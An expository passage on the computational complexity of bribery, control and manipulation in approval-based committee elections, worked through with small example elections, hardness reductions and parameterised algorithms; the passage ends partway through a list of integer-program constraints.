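# Bribery and control of approval-based committee elections: making candidates win or lose, and how hard it is to compute

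## Approval elections, the attacks on them, and how hardness is measured

In an approval-based committee election, voters fill a fixed number of seats, and each voter's ballot is the set of candidates he or she approves. A ballot can name one candidate or all of them. Scientific societies often vote this way, and the same model fits a jury picking finalists or a website choosing ten films to recommend to a group. A voting rule turns the ballots into a committee. Anyone who can alter some ballots, or decide who votes and who stands, may be able to change the result. Since the late 1980s, researchers in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, have studied how hard it is to work out which changes would achieve this.

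*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) describes the usual model, which consists of a set of candidates, a set of voters with one ballot each, and a committee size k. A rule takes these and returns one or more winning committees, each with exactly k candidates. If it returns several, they tie, and a real election needs a way to choose among them, typically a lottery.

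### Four rules and nine voters

Approval Voting (AV) and satisfaction approval voting (SAV) both score candidates individually and elect the k candidates with the highest scores. Under AV, a candidate's score is the number of voters who approve them. Under SAV, each voter has one point, split equally among the candidates they approve, so a ballot approving three candidates gives each a third of a point.

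Chamberlin–Courant approval voting (CCAV) scores a committee by the number of voters who approve at least one member, so a voter's second approved member adds nothing. Proportional approval voting (PAV) lies between AV and CCAV. A voter who approves t members of the committee adds 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t to the committee's score. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, described both CCAV and PAV in the 1890s, and Chamberlin and Courant later arrived at CCAV independently.

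An example from Lackner and Skowron's book shows that the rules serve different purposes. There are three seats and 100 voters, of whom 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. AV elects a, b and c, so 34 voters approve none of the winners. CCAV elects d, e and one of the majority's candidates, so every voter approves at least one winner. PAV gives the majority two seats and d the third, which is close to the two-to-one split among the voters.

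Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, work with an election small enough to score by hand. It has four candidates, a, b, c and p, and nine voters. Writing abc for a ballot that approves a, b and c, the ballots of voters 1 to 9 are abc, bc, a, ab, ab, ac, bcp, a and a. Seven voters approve a, five approve b, four approve c and one approves p. With k = 2 there are six possible committees:

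| Committee | AV | SAV | CCAV | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 12 | 7.00 | 9 | 10.5 |
| a, c | 11 | 6.50 | 9 | 10 |
| a, p | 8 | 5.17 | 8 | 8 |
| b, c | 9 | 3.83 | 6 | 7.5 |
| b, p | 6 | 2.50 | 5 | 5.5 |
| c, p | 5 | 2.00 | 4 | 4.5 |

AV, SAV and PAV all elect a and b. That committee has a PAV score of 10.5 because all nine voters approve at least one of the two, and voters 1, 4 and 5 add an extra half each by approving both. The committee of a and c scores 10, because all nine voters approve at least one of them but only voters 1 and 6 approve both. CCAV does not count the extra halves, so the two committees tie at nine. Candidate p is far from winning a seat under every rule.

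Six committees are easy to list, but with 100 candidates and ten seats there are about 17 trillion. Under AV and SAV, one can score each candidate separately and take the top ten. Finding a CCAV or PAV winner is itself a hard problem, and people often use versions of these two rules that fill the committee one seat at a time.

### Bribery, control and manipulation

Someone who wants to change an election's result can change the ballots or the list of participants. In bribery, an outsider chooses voters and changes their ballots within a budget ℓ. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) were the first to study its complexity, in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* In their version, one payment lets the briber rewrite a whole ballot in any way. They stress that the word "bribery" implies no moral failing in the person paid. The same mathematics can describe a campaign that spends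 money on meetings and leaflets, which is how Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2016) interpret their own problem in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections*. In shift bribery, voters rank the candidates, and the campaigner pays to move the preferred one up the rankings.

The natural small change to an approval ballot is to alter a single approval. The 2017 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues allows three such changes: adding an approval, deleting one, and moving an approval from one candidate to another on the same ballot. For example, moving voter 4's approval from b to p turns the ballot ab into ap. Each change may cost one unit or have its own price, and a price above the budget represents a change the voter would never make.

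Yang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting*, also considers operations that change a whole ballot at once. A distance bound r limits the number of candidates on which the new ballot may differ from the old. Replacing abc by bp changes the voter's approval of a, c and p, so it is allowed for r = 3 but not for r = 2. The bound reflects the idea that a bribed voter may still refuse to stray far from her real opinion.

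In control, the attacker, often the chair of the election, adds or deletes voters or candidates but leaves the voters' opinions unchanged. For example, if the chair removes candidates b and c from the nine-voter election, a and p win the two seats under any of the rules. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control for single-winner elections in 1992. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives everyday examples, such as targeted get-out-the-vote advertising and a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when dissatisfied students are absent.

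In manipulation, the voters themselves misreport their approvals, with no outsider involved. In the nine-voter election under CCAV, for example, the committees {a, b} and {a, c} tie at nine. Voter 6 approves a and c. If she submits c alone, {a, b} satisfies only eight voters while {a, c} still satisfies nine, so she is certain to get both her candidates. Hiding her approval of a is safe because the other voters elect a without her. Under AV, a single voter cannot gain by misreporting if she judges a committee by how many of her approved candidates it contains, as Yang (2023) notes in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*. Yang also proves that manipulation under AV is NP-hard, in a sense explained below, for a coalition whose members must all gain.

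The control literature uses four terms to describe how a type of attack affects a rule. A rule is immune if the attack can never succeed, and susceptible otherwise. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a fast algorithm decides whether the attacker can succeed, and resistant if that question is computationally hard. AV, for example, is immune to adding candidates to make p win, because a new candidate takes no approvals away from the others.

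### Some winning committee, every one, or none

A constructive attacker wants a preferred candidate p elected. A destructive attacker wants to keep out a set J of target candidates. The destructive goal may be attainable when the constructive one is not, which is how Hemaspaandra and colleagues answer the objection that a rational attacker would have only the constructive goal. For single-winner approval voting, they show that adding candidates can never make someone the sole winner but can stop someone from being the sole winner, and that a fast algorithm can find how to do so. Deleting rivals can make a candidate win but can never unseat the candidate with the most approvals.

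Because committees can tie, "elected" can mean that p belongs to at least one winning committee or, more strictly, to all of them. The 2017 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues uses the weaker definition, as do Bredereck and colleagues. Yang uses the stronger one in the 2023 paper, arguing that an attacker who does not know how the organisers will break ties, or knows that they will draw lots, wants p to be elected whichever committee is chosen.

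The destructive goal usually requires that no member of J belong to any winning committee. For a single target p, this is the negation of the weaker constructive goal, that some winning committee contains p. It is not the negation of the stronger goal, that every winning committee contains p, which fails as soon as one winning committee lacks p. The CCAV tie in the nine-voter election shows the difference. Candidate a is in both winning committees, b is in one, and p is in neither. So b meets the weaker constructive goal but not the stronger one, and the destructive goal against b is not met. For a larger J, the destructive goal requires that the weaker constructive goal fail for each target individually.

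Older work on single-winner elections defines a successful destructive attack differently. Hemaspaandra and colleagues count the attack as a success when the target is no longer the only winner, so a tie is enough. Being the only winner is a stronger goal than being one of several, and the attack needs to prevent only the stronger one.

The two goals contradict each other for a fixed set of ballots, so with a budget of zero the two attack problems have opposite answers. The destructive problem is then to decide whether p is in no winning committee, which Yang calls Non-Winner Determination. With a positive budget, both attackers can succeed from the same starting ballots. In the example, b already has a seat under AV, so a constructive attacker for b needs no changes. A destructive attacker can add two approvals for c, say on the ballots of voters 3 and 8, which gives c six approvals to b's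 five and leaves b out of the only winning committee.

An easy constructive problem does not always make the destructive one easy. It does with one seat, if the rule always elects somebody and the constructive attacker accepts a tie. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that an attacker who wants to stop the target c from winning alone can then check, for each rival, whether it can bring that rival to at least a tie for first place. This argument fails with two or more seats, because a rival can win a seat beside c.

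### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" can be verified in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Bribery under AV is in NP because the evidence is a list of changes, which one can verify by making them and counting again. Under CCAV and PAV the recount is hard, so it is not obvious that bribery is in NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

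The obvious way to solve an NP-hard problem is to try every possible solution. A briber who can rewrite whole ballots must choose which voters to bribe. With nine voters there are 2^9 = 512 groups to consider, and with 100 voters there are about 1.3 × 10^30.

Sometimes a problem is hard only when one aspect of the input is large. Parameterised complexity studies this by singling out a number, the parameter, such as the number of candidates m, the number of voters n, the committee size k or the budget ℓ. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(parameter) times a polynomial in the input size. The function f may grow very quickly, but the polynomial's exponent does not depend on the parameter. A problem is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter, with an exponent that may grow with the parameter. Trying every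 committee of size k among m candidates takes roughly m^k steps, so it is an XP algorithm for the parameter k.

If the parameter is 10 and the input size is 1,000, an FPT algorithm with running time 2^10 × 1,000 needs about a million steps, which takes about a thousandth of a second on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. An XP algorithm with running time 1,000^10 needs 10^30 steps, which would take the same machine more than thirty trillion years.

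The classes W[1], W[2] and so on lie between FPT and XP, each containing the one before. Complexity theorists believe that a problem hard for any of them is not FPT, so W[1]-hardness for the committee size k means, roughly, that the running time will have k in the exponent of the input size. Para-NP-hardness is worse, because the problem is NP-hard even when the parameter is a constant. Some attacks on committee elections are NP-hard even with a single seat to fill, so they have no XP algorithm for k unless P = NP.

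### Reductions and the problems they start from

To prove that a problem B is hard, one reduces a known hard problem A to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. Translating an instance of A and then running a fast algorithm for B would solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A.

Faliszewski and colleagues give one of the shortest examples in their 2006 bribery paper. It uses the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers with an even total 2S can be split into two parts with equal sums. The corresponding election has two candidates, p and c, and one voter for each number. The voter for the number s has s votes and charges s to switch. All voters initially support c, the briber's budget is S, and p needs at least half of the 2S votes. Since each vote costs one unit, the briber can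 buy at most S votes, so p can reach half exactly when some group of voters has S votes in total. For the numbers 3, 3, 3 and 1, the target is 5, which no group reaches. The briber can buy at most four votes, and p loses by six to four. For 3, 2, 4 and 1, the briber buys the first two voters and p ties. A fast method for deciding whether the briber can succeed would therefore also solve Partition quickly.

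A reduction for parameterised hardness must also ensure that the new parameter value depends only on the old one, not on the size of the input. For example, a set of vertices in a graph is independent, meaning that no edge joins two of them, exactly when the remaining vertices touch every edge. So a graph with 1,000 vertices has ten independent ones exactly when 990 vertices suffice to touch every edge. This gives a valid ordinary reduction from Independent Set to Vertex Cover, but not a parameterised one, because the new value, 990, depends on the number of vertices as well as on the old value, 10. Independent Set is in fact W[1]-hard, while Vertex Cover is FPT.

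Most hardness proofs about attacks on committees start from one of four problems:

- Independent Set: given a graph and a number κ, are there κ vertices with no edge between any two of them? It is W[1]-hard for κ.
- Clique: given the same input, are there κ vertices with an edge between every two? Swapping edges and non-edges turns this into Independent Set with the same κ, so it too is W[1]-hard.
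- Set Cover: given a collection of sets and a number h, can one pick h of the sets that together contain every element? It is W[2]-hard for h, and if P ≠ NP no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a cover within a constant factor of the smallest.
- Exact cover by triples: given 3κ elements and a collection of three-element sets, can one pick κ of the triples so that each element lies in exactly one? With the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and third will do.

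Hardness proofs often use restricted versions of problems that remain hard, such as those with graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges, or triples in which every element occurs exactly three times. If the vertices become candidates and each edge becomes a voter who approves its two endpoints, every candidate gets the same number of approvals, so the proof can start from an election in which the rivals are tied.

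### Lenstra's theorem

The main tool for proving that a problem is FPT is a theorem about integer programs. An integer program is a system of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Solving one is NP-hard in general, but Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that the problem is FPT when the parameter is the number of unknowns, k, so an algorithm can decide whether a solution exists in time f(k) times a polynomial in the length of the program.

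Bribery with few candidates fits this well, because voters with the same ballot are interchangeable. Write x(A, B) for the number of voters whose ballot the briber changes from A to B, where B may equal A. In the nine-voter election, three voters submitted the ballot a, and x(a, ap) = 2 means that the briber adds an approval for p to two of those ballots. With m candidates there are 2^m possible ballots, so there are at most 4^m unknowns. The example has four candidates, which allows up to 256 unknowns, but it needs only 96 because only six different ballots occur, each with sixteen possible replacements.

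The constraints are all linear. For each original ballot A, the numbers x(A, B) must add up to the number of voters who submitted A, and the total cost must not exceed ℓ. One then guesses a committee W that contains p and requires its score to be at least that of every other committee. This requirement is linear because a given ballot contributes a fixed amount to a given committee's score under each of the four rules. Solving one such program for each guess of W shows whether the bribery can succeed. Bredereck and colleagues guess the committee in the same way for ranked ballots, and Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) use integer programs to obtain FPT algorithms for unit-price bribery under all four rules.

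The number of voters appears only on the right-hand side of some equations, so an election with nine million voters is hardly more difficult to solve than one with nine. The running time depends mainly on the number of candidates. Ravi Kannan later improved Lenstra's bound, but even the improved f is the number of unknowns raised to a multiple of that number, which is too large at 96 unknowns to be a useful guarantee. Ordinary software may still solve the program quickly.

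### Hardness as protection, and the case against it

The wish for hardness results grew out of an impossibility theorem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under every rule for choosing one winner from three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter is a dictator or some candidate can never win. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* that even when a profitable lie exists, it may take too long to find.

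They first found that a voter can manipulate many familiar rules in polynomial time with a simple greedy procedure, which was not the result they wanted. The procedure puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. But they also found a rule that is hard to manipulate. It ranks candidates by their number of head-to-head victories and breaks ties by the total victories of the opponents each has beaten, a method that chess federations use in tournaments. The winner under this rule is easy to compute, but deciding whether a voter can manipulate the result is NP-complete.

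The study of control followed in 1992 and that of bribery in 2006. In the 2006 work, Faliszewski and colleagues found that the hardness of an attack depends heavily on its details. For single-winner approval voting, manipulation is in P and buying whole ballots is NP-complete, but bribery is in P when the briber pays for local changes to a ballot.

Schierreich (2024), in *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era*, uses the idea's later name, the "complexity shield", and lists ways round it. An attacker facing an NP-hard problem can use an algorithm that works only on some elections, such as those with few candidates, accept an attack that costs somewhat more than the cheapest one, or use an exponential-time algorithm with as small a base as possible. Schierreich is mainly concerned with quantum computing. Grover's algorithm, the best-known general quantum search, needs only about the square root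 of the number of trials that checking every group would take, so it could search the 1.3 × 10^30 groups that can be formed from 100 voters in about 10^15 steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so a larger electorate cancels the gain.

A more damaging objection is that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Any given fast algorithm must fail on some elections, but those elections may never occur. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) illustrates this with Partition, which is NP-hard but easy when the numbers are of moderate size. The reduction above has the same weakness, since the 2006 bribery paper reports that plurality bribery with weights and prices is in P if either the weights or the prices are small.

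Faliszewski and Procaccia also survey evidence that manipulation is usually easy. Under the Borda rule, voters give more points to candidates they rank higher. Whenever a coalition can manipulate a Borda election, a greedy algorithm either finds a way to do it or would find one if the coalition had one more member. For a broad class of rules, coalitions much larger than the square root of the number of voters almost always succeed and much smaller ones almost never do, so the cases that might be hard are mostly those with coalitions near that size. Work that Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan began in 2008 shows that, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship, a single voter who lies at random has a non-negligible chance of gaining by it. That result assumes that every ranking is equally likely for every voter, which is not true of real electorates, and in 2010 Faliszewski and Procaccia still regarded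 it as an open question whether manipulation is usually easy. All of this evidence concerns manipulation with ranked ballots, and it does not automatically apply to bribery in elections with approval ballots and several seats.

The usual defence of worst-case analysis, given in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008), is that it has to come first. There is no need to ask how often a problem is hard if it is in P, and if worst-case hardness can't be proved, average-case hardness will be even harder to prove. This is a good reason to do the research, but a much weaker reason to trust that hardness protects real elections. Polynomial-time attacks are also stronger evidence about real elections than NP-hardness proofs, because such an attack works on every election, including typical ones, while a proof of NP-hardness rules out only an algorithm that is always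 fast and always right. FPT results weaken the protection too, because many real elections have few candidates.

Whether hardness is welcome depends on a person's goals. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014) notes that, for control, a designer who wants to shield an election hopes for hardness, while a campaign strategist hopes for a fast algorithm. A losing candidate who wants to know how many more approvals would have been enough also hopes for a fast algorithm, and Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) have this use in mind for bribery.

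All the hardness results also rest on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for an attack only if P ≠ NP. Bartholdi and colleagues wrote in 1989 that the evidence for this is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Results that rule out good approximations usually need the same assumption. W[1]- and W[2]-hardness rest on the stronger assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. If P = NP, then FPT = W[1], but FPT could equal W[1] even if P ≠ NP. The algorithms need no such assumptions.

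## Approval Voting: changing single approvals and rewriting whole ballots

Under AV, adding or deleting one approval changes only that candidate's score, by one, so bribery is mostly a matter of counting. Candidate p belongs to at least one winning committee exactly when fewer than k candidates have more approvals than p. A destructive attacker succeeds exactly when at least k candidates outside J have more approvals than the target in J with the most approvals. Bribery becomes difficult to compute only when payments interfere with one another, which can happen when moves have different prices or when the briber pays for whole ballots.

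### Getting p elected, one approval at a time

In the nine-voter election with two seats, candidates a, b, c and p have seven, five, four and one approvals, respectively. Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) calculate that, to join a winning committee, p needs four approvals added, seven deleted or three moved.

A greedy algorithm solves the problem for additions. Adding approvals for other candidates does not help p, so the briber adds approvals only for p until p ties with the holder of the last seat. Here that is b, with five approvals, so p needs four more. If additions have different prices, the briber starts with the cheapest ballots that do not yet approve p.

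Deletions cannot raise p's score, so the briber has to lower rivals' scores until at most k − 1 candidates remain ahead of p. Each deletion affects only one candidate, so the briber can price each rival separately by adding up the cheapest deletions that bring that rival down to p's score. The briber then leaves the k − 1 most expensive rivals alone and pulls down the others. In the example, bringing a, b and c down to one approval would take six, four and three deletions, so the briber leaves a alone and pays for seven deletions to lower b and c. When prices differ, the rivals left alone need not be the most popular ones, because a popular candidate's supporters may be cheap to persuade.

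Moving an approval from a candidate b to p lowers b's score and raises p's. How far p's rivals must fall depends on p's final score, which depends on how many moves the briber makes, so the algorithm tries every threshold T from zero to the number of voters. For each T, it sets aside the k − 1 candidates with the most approvals, who can keep their seats. While any other candidate ahead of p has more than T approvals, it moves one of that candidate's approvals to p. It then moves approvals to p from any candidate, stopping as soon as p belongs to a winning committee. A suitable ballot always exists, because if a candidate has more approvals than p, some voter approves that candidate but not p.

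In the example, the algorithm sets a aside. With T = 5, b and c can keep all their approvals, but p needs four moves to reach five. With T = 4, b has to lose one approval and p needs three moves. With T = 3, b has to lose two approvals and c one, again three moves. For example, moving b's approvals on ballots 1 and 2 and c's approval on ballot 6 to p leaves p with four approvals and b and c with three each.

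### Moves with different prices

When moves have different prices, the algorithm for moves can no longer treat ballots as interchangeable, because a voter can give p only one approval. If the briber moves b's approval on ballot 1 to p because that move is cheap, they can no longer move c's approval on that ballot to p, even though that might have been more useful.

With a single seat, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) treats it as a minimum-cost flow problem, which is to find the cheapest way to send a given number of units through a network whose links have capacities and prices. Polynomial-time algorithms for this are well known. Each approval is a unit of flow. It starts with the candidate who holds it on a given ballot, may move to another candidate on the same ballot at the price of that move, and then joins the total of the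 candidate who ends up with it. Each link from a ballot to a total has a capacity of one, so no voter can approve the same candidate twice. Each total has a capacity of K, so no rival gets more than K approvals, and a large extra price on every total except p's makes the cheapest flow send as many approvals as possible to p. The algorithm repeats this for every K and checks whether p reaches K within the budget. With an extra slot for unused approvals, the same network can also handle priced additions and deletions.

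With several seats, up to k − 1 rivals may finish above p, so the briber has to decide which rivals to exempt from the cap. If the winning committee and the score of its weakest member are given, a flow computation again finds the cheapest bribery that produces them, so the difficulty lies in choosing among the many possible committees. Faliszewski and colleagues try all the committees to show that the problem with priced moves is FPT in the number of candidates. The same approach shows that it is in XP for the committee size k.

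The general problem is NP-hard, even if every move must go to p. The proof is a reduction from Independent Set on graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges, a case that is still NP-hard. Suppose the graph has N vertices and the question is whether it has an independent set of size h. The election has one candidate for each vertex, plus p. For each edge, there is a voter who approves the edge's two endpoints and charges one unit per move. Another 3h voters approve every vertex candidate and charge 3h + 1 per move, which exceeds the budget of 3h. There are N − h + 1 seats for N + 1 candidates, so exactly h candidates lose.

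At the start p has no approvals, and every vertex candidate has 3h + 3, three of them from edge voters. For p to win a seat, at least h vertex candidates must end up with no more approvals than p. The budget allows 3h moves, so p can reach at most 3h approvals, and each of those h candidates has to lose at least three. That takes all 3h moves, so every move must take an approval from one of the h candidates and give it to p. The budget allows such moves only on edge voters' ballots. If two of the h vertices shared an edge, the voter for that edge would have to give both approvals to p, but a ballot can approve p only once. The h vertices must therefore be independent. Conversely, if the graph has h independent vertices, the briber moves the approvals on their 3h edges to p, and p ties with them.

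A triangular prism, which has six corners and nine edges with three edges at each corner, illustrates the reduction. For h = 2, the election has seven candidates, five seats, nine edge voters and six expensive voters, and each corner has nine approvals. A corner of the top triangle and a corner of the bottom triangle that is not directly below it share no edge. If the briber changes the six approvals that these two corners get from edge voters into approvals for p, then p and the two corners have six approvals each, and the other four corners still have nine. Those four win seats, and p ties with the two corners for the fifth. For h = 3 the bribery fails, because any three corners include two from the same triangle, and these share an edge.

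The reduction uses only two prices, one unit and more than the budget, so the problem is hard even when some voters will make a change for one unit and others will refuse. Faliszewski and colleagues also state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bribery whose cost is within a constant factor of the cheapest, even when all moves go to p.

If every move must go to p, the problem is FPT in the number of voters, n. Each voter can then move at most one approval, so at most n candidates lose an approval. A candidate's type is the set of voters who approve them, and there are at most 2^n types. A candidate who loses approvals changes type. For each pair of types, the algorithm needs to keep only the n candidates for whom that change is cheapest, because no solution uses more than n of them. This leaves at most n × 2^(2n) candidates to consider, however many stood, and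 the algorithm tries every set of moves among them. If approvals may also move between rivals, the paper gives only an XP algorithm for this parameter.

### Keeping candidates out, one approval at a time

Yang (2020) gives polynomial-time algorithms for excluding a whole set J by single additions or single deletions. With additions, the targets' scores don't change as long as the attacker never approves a target. Let s be the highest score in J. The attacker needs k candidates outside J with at least s + 1 approvals, so the algorithm picks the k who need the fewest extra approvals to reach that score. This attack is impossible if every voter approves the same target, because no candidate can then get more approvals than that target.

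With deletions, the attacker repeatedly removes an approval from whichever target has the most, until k candidates outside J each have more approvals than every target. This is impossible if fewer than k candidates outside J have any approvals, since even a target with none would then tie for a seat.

Suppose the attacker wants to keep a out of the two seats in the nine-voter election. Candidate a has seven approvals, so b and c both need eight, which takes three additions for b and four for c, seven in all. Bringing a below c's four approvals takes only four deletions. Getting p elected took the reverse, four additions or seven deletions. In both cases, the method that needs fewer changes acts directly on the candidate the attacker cares about, while the other changes the scores of two rivals.

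*Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election* (Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) completes the analysis for a single target by adding moves and prices. It focuses mainly on elections in which the voters or candidates lie on a line, but it also settles the unrestricted case, where the destructive problems have the same complexity as the constructive ones. Both are in P for additions and deletions at any prices. For moves, both are in P at unit prices and NP-complete when each move has its own price.

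Prices make little difference for additions and deletions. With additions, the attacker finds the cheapest way to lift each rival above the target and pays for the k cheapest of these. With deletions, the attacker removes the target's approvals, cheapest first, until the target is off the committee.

Their algorithm for moves at unit prices tries every possible final score t for the target. For each t, it takes approvals from the target and gives each one to the candidate with the highest score among those not yet above t. To exclude a, it can choose t = 4. It moves one of a's approvals to c, which raises c from four to five, and the other two can go to p. Since b already has five, these three moves are enough, the same number that p needed to get in. The algorithm needs an extra step if every voter who approves the target also approves all the other candidates. The target then has no approval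 that can move, so the algorithm takes spare approvals from candidates at least two ahead of the target and gives them to candidates level with it.

The hardness proof for priced moves again uses Independent Set, on graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges, D. There is a candidate for each vertex, a candidate for each edge, and the target. D − 1 voters approve only the target and will not change. Each edge also has a voter who approves only the target but will move that approval for free to either endpoint of the edge or to the edge's own candidate. All other moves cost one unit. The budget is zero, and there are h seats. The target can't fall below D − 1 approvals, so h other candidates need at least D each to overtake it. An edge candidate can get only one, and a vertex candidate can get D only if the voters for all its edges choose it. Each of those voters has only one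 approval, so h candidates can overtake the target only if no two of their vertices are joined by an edge.

In the prism with h = 2, the target starts with eleven approvals, nine from edge voters and two from voters who will not change. The six voters on the edges of the two independent corners move their approvals to those corners, so each corner gets three. The other three edge voters move theirs to their own edge candidates, which leaves the target with two approvals.

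Because the budget is zero, this proof also rules out approximation. An algorithm that always spent at most a hundred times the minimum would have to spend nothing whenever a free bribery exists, so it would solve Independent Set. The number of seats equals h, so the destructive problem with priced moves is also W[1]-hard for the committee size. Kusek and colleagues add that their results for a single target still hold if the attacker only needs at least one winning committee to leave the target out. According to *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026), computing how many single changes it takes to alter the set of winning committees in any way is also polynomial under AV.

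### Rewriting whole ballots

A briber who pays per ballot can make several changes for one payment. Faliszewski and colleagues showed in 2006 that this makes bribery in approval voting computationally hard even with a single seat. A bought ballot should obviously approve only p, so the hard part is choosing which ballots to buy.

Yang studies the destructive version for committees. The attacker may change up to ℓ ballots, each by at most r candidates, and may be free to make any change, or allowed only to add approvals, or only to delete them. His results depend on whether there are many targets or many seats:

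| Permitted change | One seat, many targets | One target, many seats |
|---|---|---|
| Any | NP-hard for r ≥ 4 | W[1]-hard in ℓ and k for r ≥ 3 |
| Additions only | Polynomial for every r | W[1]-hard in ℓ and k for r ≥ 2 |
| Deletions only | NP-hard for r ≥ 3 | Polynomial for every r |

Two separate difficulties produce this pattern. With many targets, the attacker must bring all of them down by changing a few ballots, which is a covering problem. With many seats, the attacker must choose which candidates to lift above the target. An attacker who can only add approvals avoids the first difficulty, and one who can only delete them avoids the second. An attacker who may make any change can face both.

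A small election illustrates the covering problem. Nine candidates form a three-by-three grid, and nine voters each approve the three candidates in one row, column or diagonal, with diagonals wrapping round at the edges, so that every candidate in the grid has three approvals. A tenth candidate, p, has none. There is one seat, and the attacker may rewrite three ballots. All nine candidates in the grid are targets, so keeping them out means making p the only winner.

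The best way to rewrite a ballot is to replace its three names with p. Rewriting three ballots this way gives p three approvals, so every candidate in the grid has to lose at least one. Three ballots contain nine names, which is just enough if they do not overlap. Rewriting the three rows therefore works, whereas rewriting two rows and a column leaves two candidates with three approvals, tied with p.

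Yang's general proof works the same way. It starts from exact cover by triples, with 3κ elements and 3κ triples, where each element is in exactly three triples. Each element is a candidate and a target, and each triple is a voter who approves its three elements. Another κ − 3 voters per element approve only that element, so every target has κ approvals. The attacker may rewrite κ ballots. These can give p at most κ approvals, so each target must lose at least one, which is possible only if the rewritten ballots form an exact cover. Replacing three approved candidates with one other changes a voter's approval of four candidates, which is why the result starts at r = 4.

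A similar election works when the attacker can only delete approvals. Three extra voters approve p alone, and there are no other single-name ballots, so p and all the targets each start with three approvals. The attacker can empty κ ballots and wins exactly when those ballots cover all the elements. Emptying a ballot removes three names, so r = 3 is enough.

### Choosing whom to lift

Yang proves hardness for a single target by a reduction from Clique. Every vertex of the graph again has the same number of edges, and κ is the size of the clique sought. Each vertex is a candidate, and there are κ seats. For each edge there is a voter who approves everybody except the two endpoints, so these voters all approve the target. Further voters approve every candidate except the target, and their number is chosen so that each vertex candidate trails the target by (κ − 1)(κ + 2)/2 − 1 approvals. The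 attacker may rewrite κ(κ − 1)/2 ballots, the number of edges in a clique of κ vertices.

The best change to an edge voter's ballot is to remove the target and add the two missing endpoints, a distance of three. If the attacker does this on as many ballots as the budget allows, the target loses κ(κ − 1)/2 approvals and its lead over an unchanged vertex candidate shrinks to κ − 2. So κ vertex candidates must each gain at least κ − 1 approvals, or κ(κ − 1) in total. Each rewritten ballot adds two, so the budget allows exactly the required number of added approvals, and none of them can go to other vertices. The edge for each rewritten ballot must therefore join two of the κ chosen vertices. There are κ(κ − 1)/2 such edges, so those vertices form a clique.

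For κ = 3, the target starts four approvals ahead and the attacker can rewrite three ballots. That cuts the lead to one, so three candidates must gain two approvals each, which requires the three edges to form a triangle. The number of seats and the budget depend only on κ, so the problem is W[1]-hard in ℓ and k. It is therefore still hard for an attacker with a small budget, few seats and only one target if there are many candidates.

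If the attacker can only add approvals, the target's score does not fall. Yang changes the number of extra voters so that the vertex candidates trail by κ − 2 from the start, and the rest of the argument is the same. Each changed ballot gains two approvals, so the hardness starts at r = 2. With one seat, the attacker adds the most popular candidate outside J to as many ballots as necessary. Adding other candidates to those ballots does not help.

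### Why deletions alone are easier

An attacker who can only delete approvals has no reason to take any from a candidate outside the target set J, so those candidates' scores stay fixed. If s is the k-th highest of these scores, every target must end with at most s − 1 approvals. The attacker knows this limit from the start and only needs to look at which targets each ballot approves. Yang uses this in algorithms for three different situations.

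If r = 1, each bought ballot can drop only one name, and the problem becomes one of matching. A target with x ≥ s approvals needs to lose x − s + 1 of them, so the algorithm makes that many copies of the target and links each copy to every ballot that approves the target. It then looks for a matching, a set of links in which no copy and no ballot appears twice. The attack succeeds if there are at most ℓ copies in total and some matching includes them all. Fast algorithms for finding the largest matching have existed since the 1960s.

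Suppose that in the nine-voter election there is one seat and the attacker wants to exclude both a and b. The strongest other candidate is c, with four approvals, so a and b must both fall to three, which takes four deletions for a and two for b. With r = 1, these deletions must come from six different ballots, for example a from ballots 3, 6, 8 and 9 and b from ballots 2 and 7.

With r = 2, four ballots are enough. The attacker deletes both names from ballots 4 and 5, and deletes candidate a from ballots 3 and 8. Larger values of r can reduce the number of ballots further, but finding the best combination becomes the covering problem, which is hard from r = 3. Yang's results do not settle the case r = 2 for a large set J.

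If there are few targets, an integer program finds the best combination for any r. Voters who approve the same targets are interchangeable, whatever else they approve. For each set A of targets, let n(A) be the number of voters who approve exactly those targets. For each subset B of A with at most r members, let x(A, B) be the number of those voters from whose ballots the attacker deletes exactly the names in B. The constraints are as follows:

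- The sum of all the x(A, B) is at most ℓ.
- For each A, the sum of x(A, B) over all B is at most n(A).
- For each target c, the number of approvals c started with, minus the sum of x(A, B) over all B that contain c, is at most s − 1.

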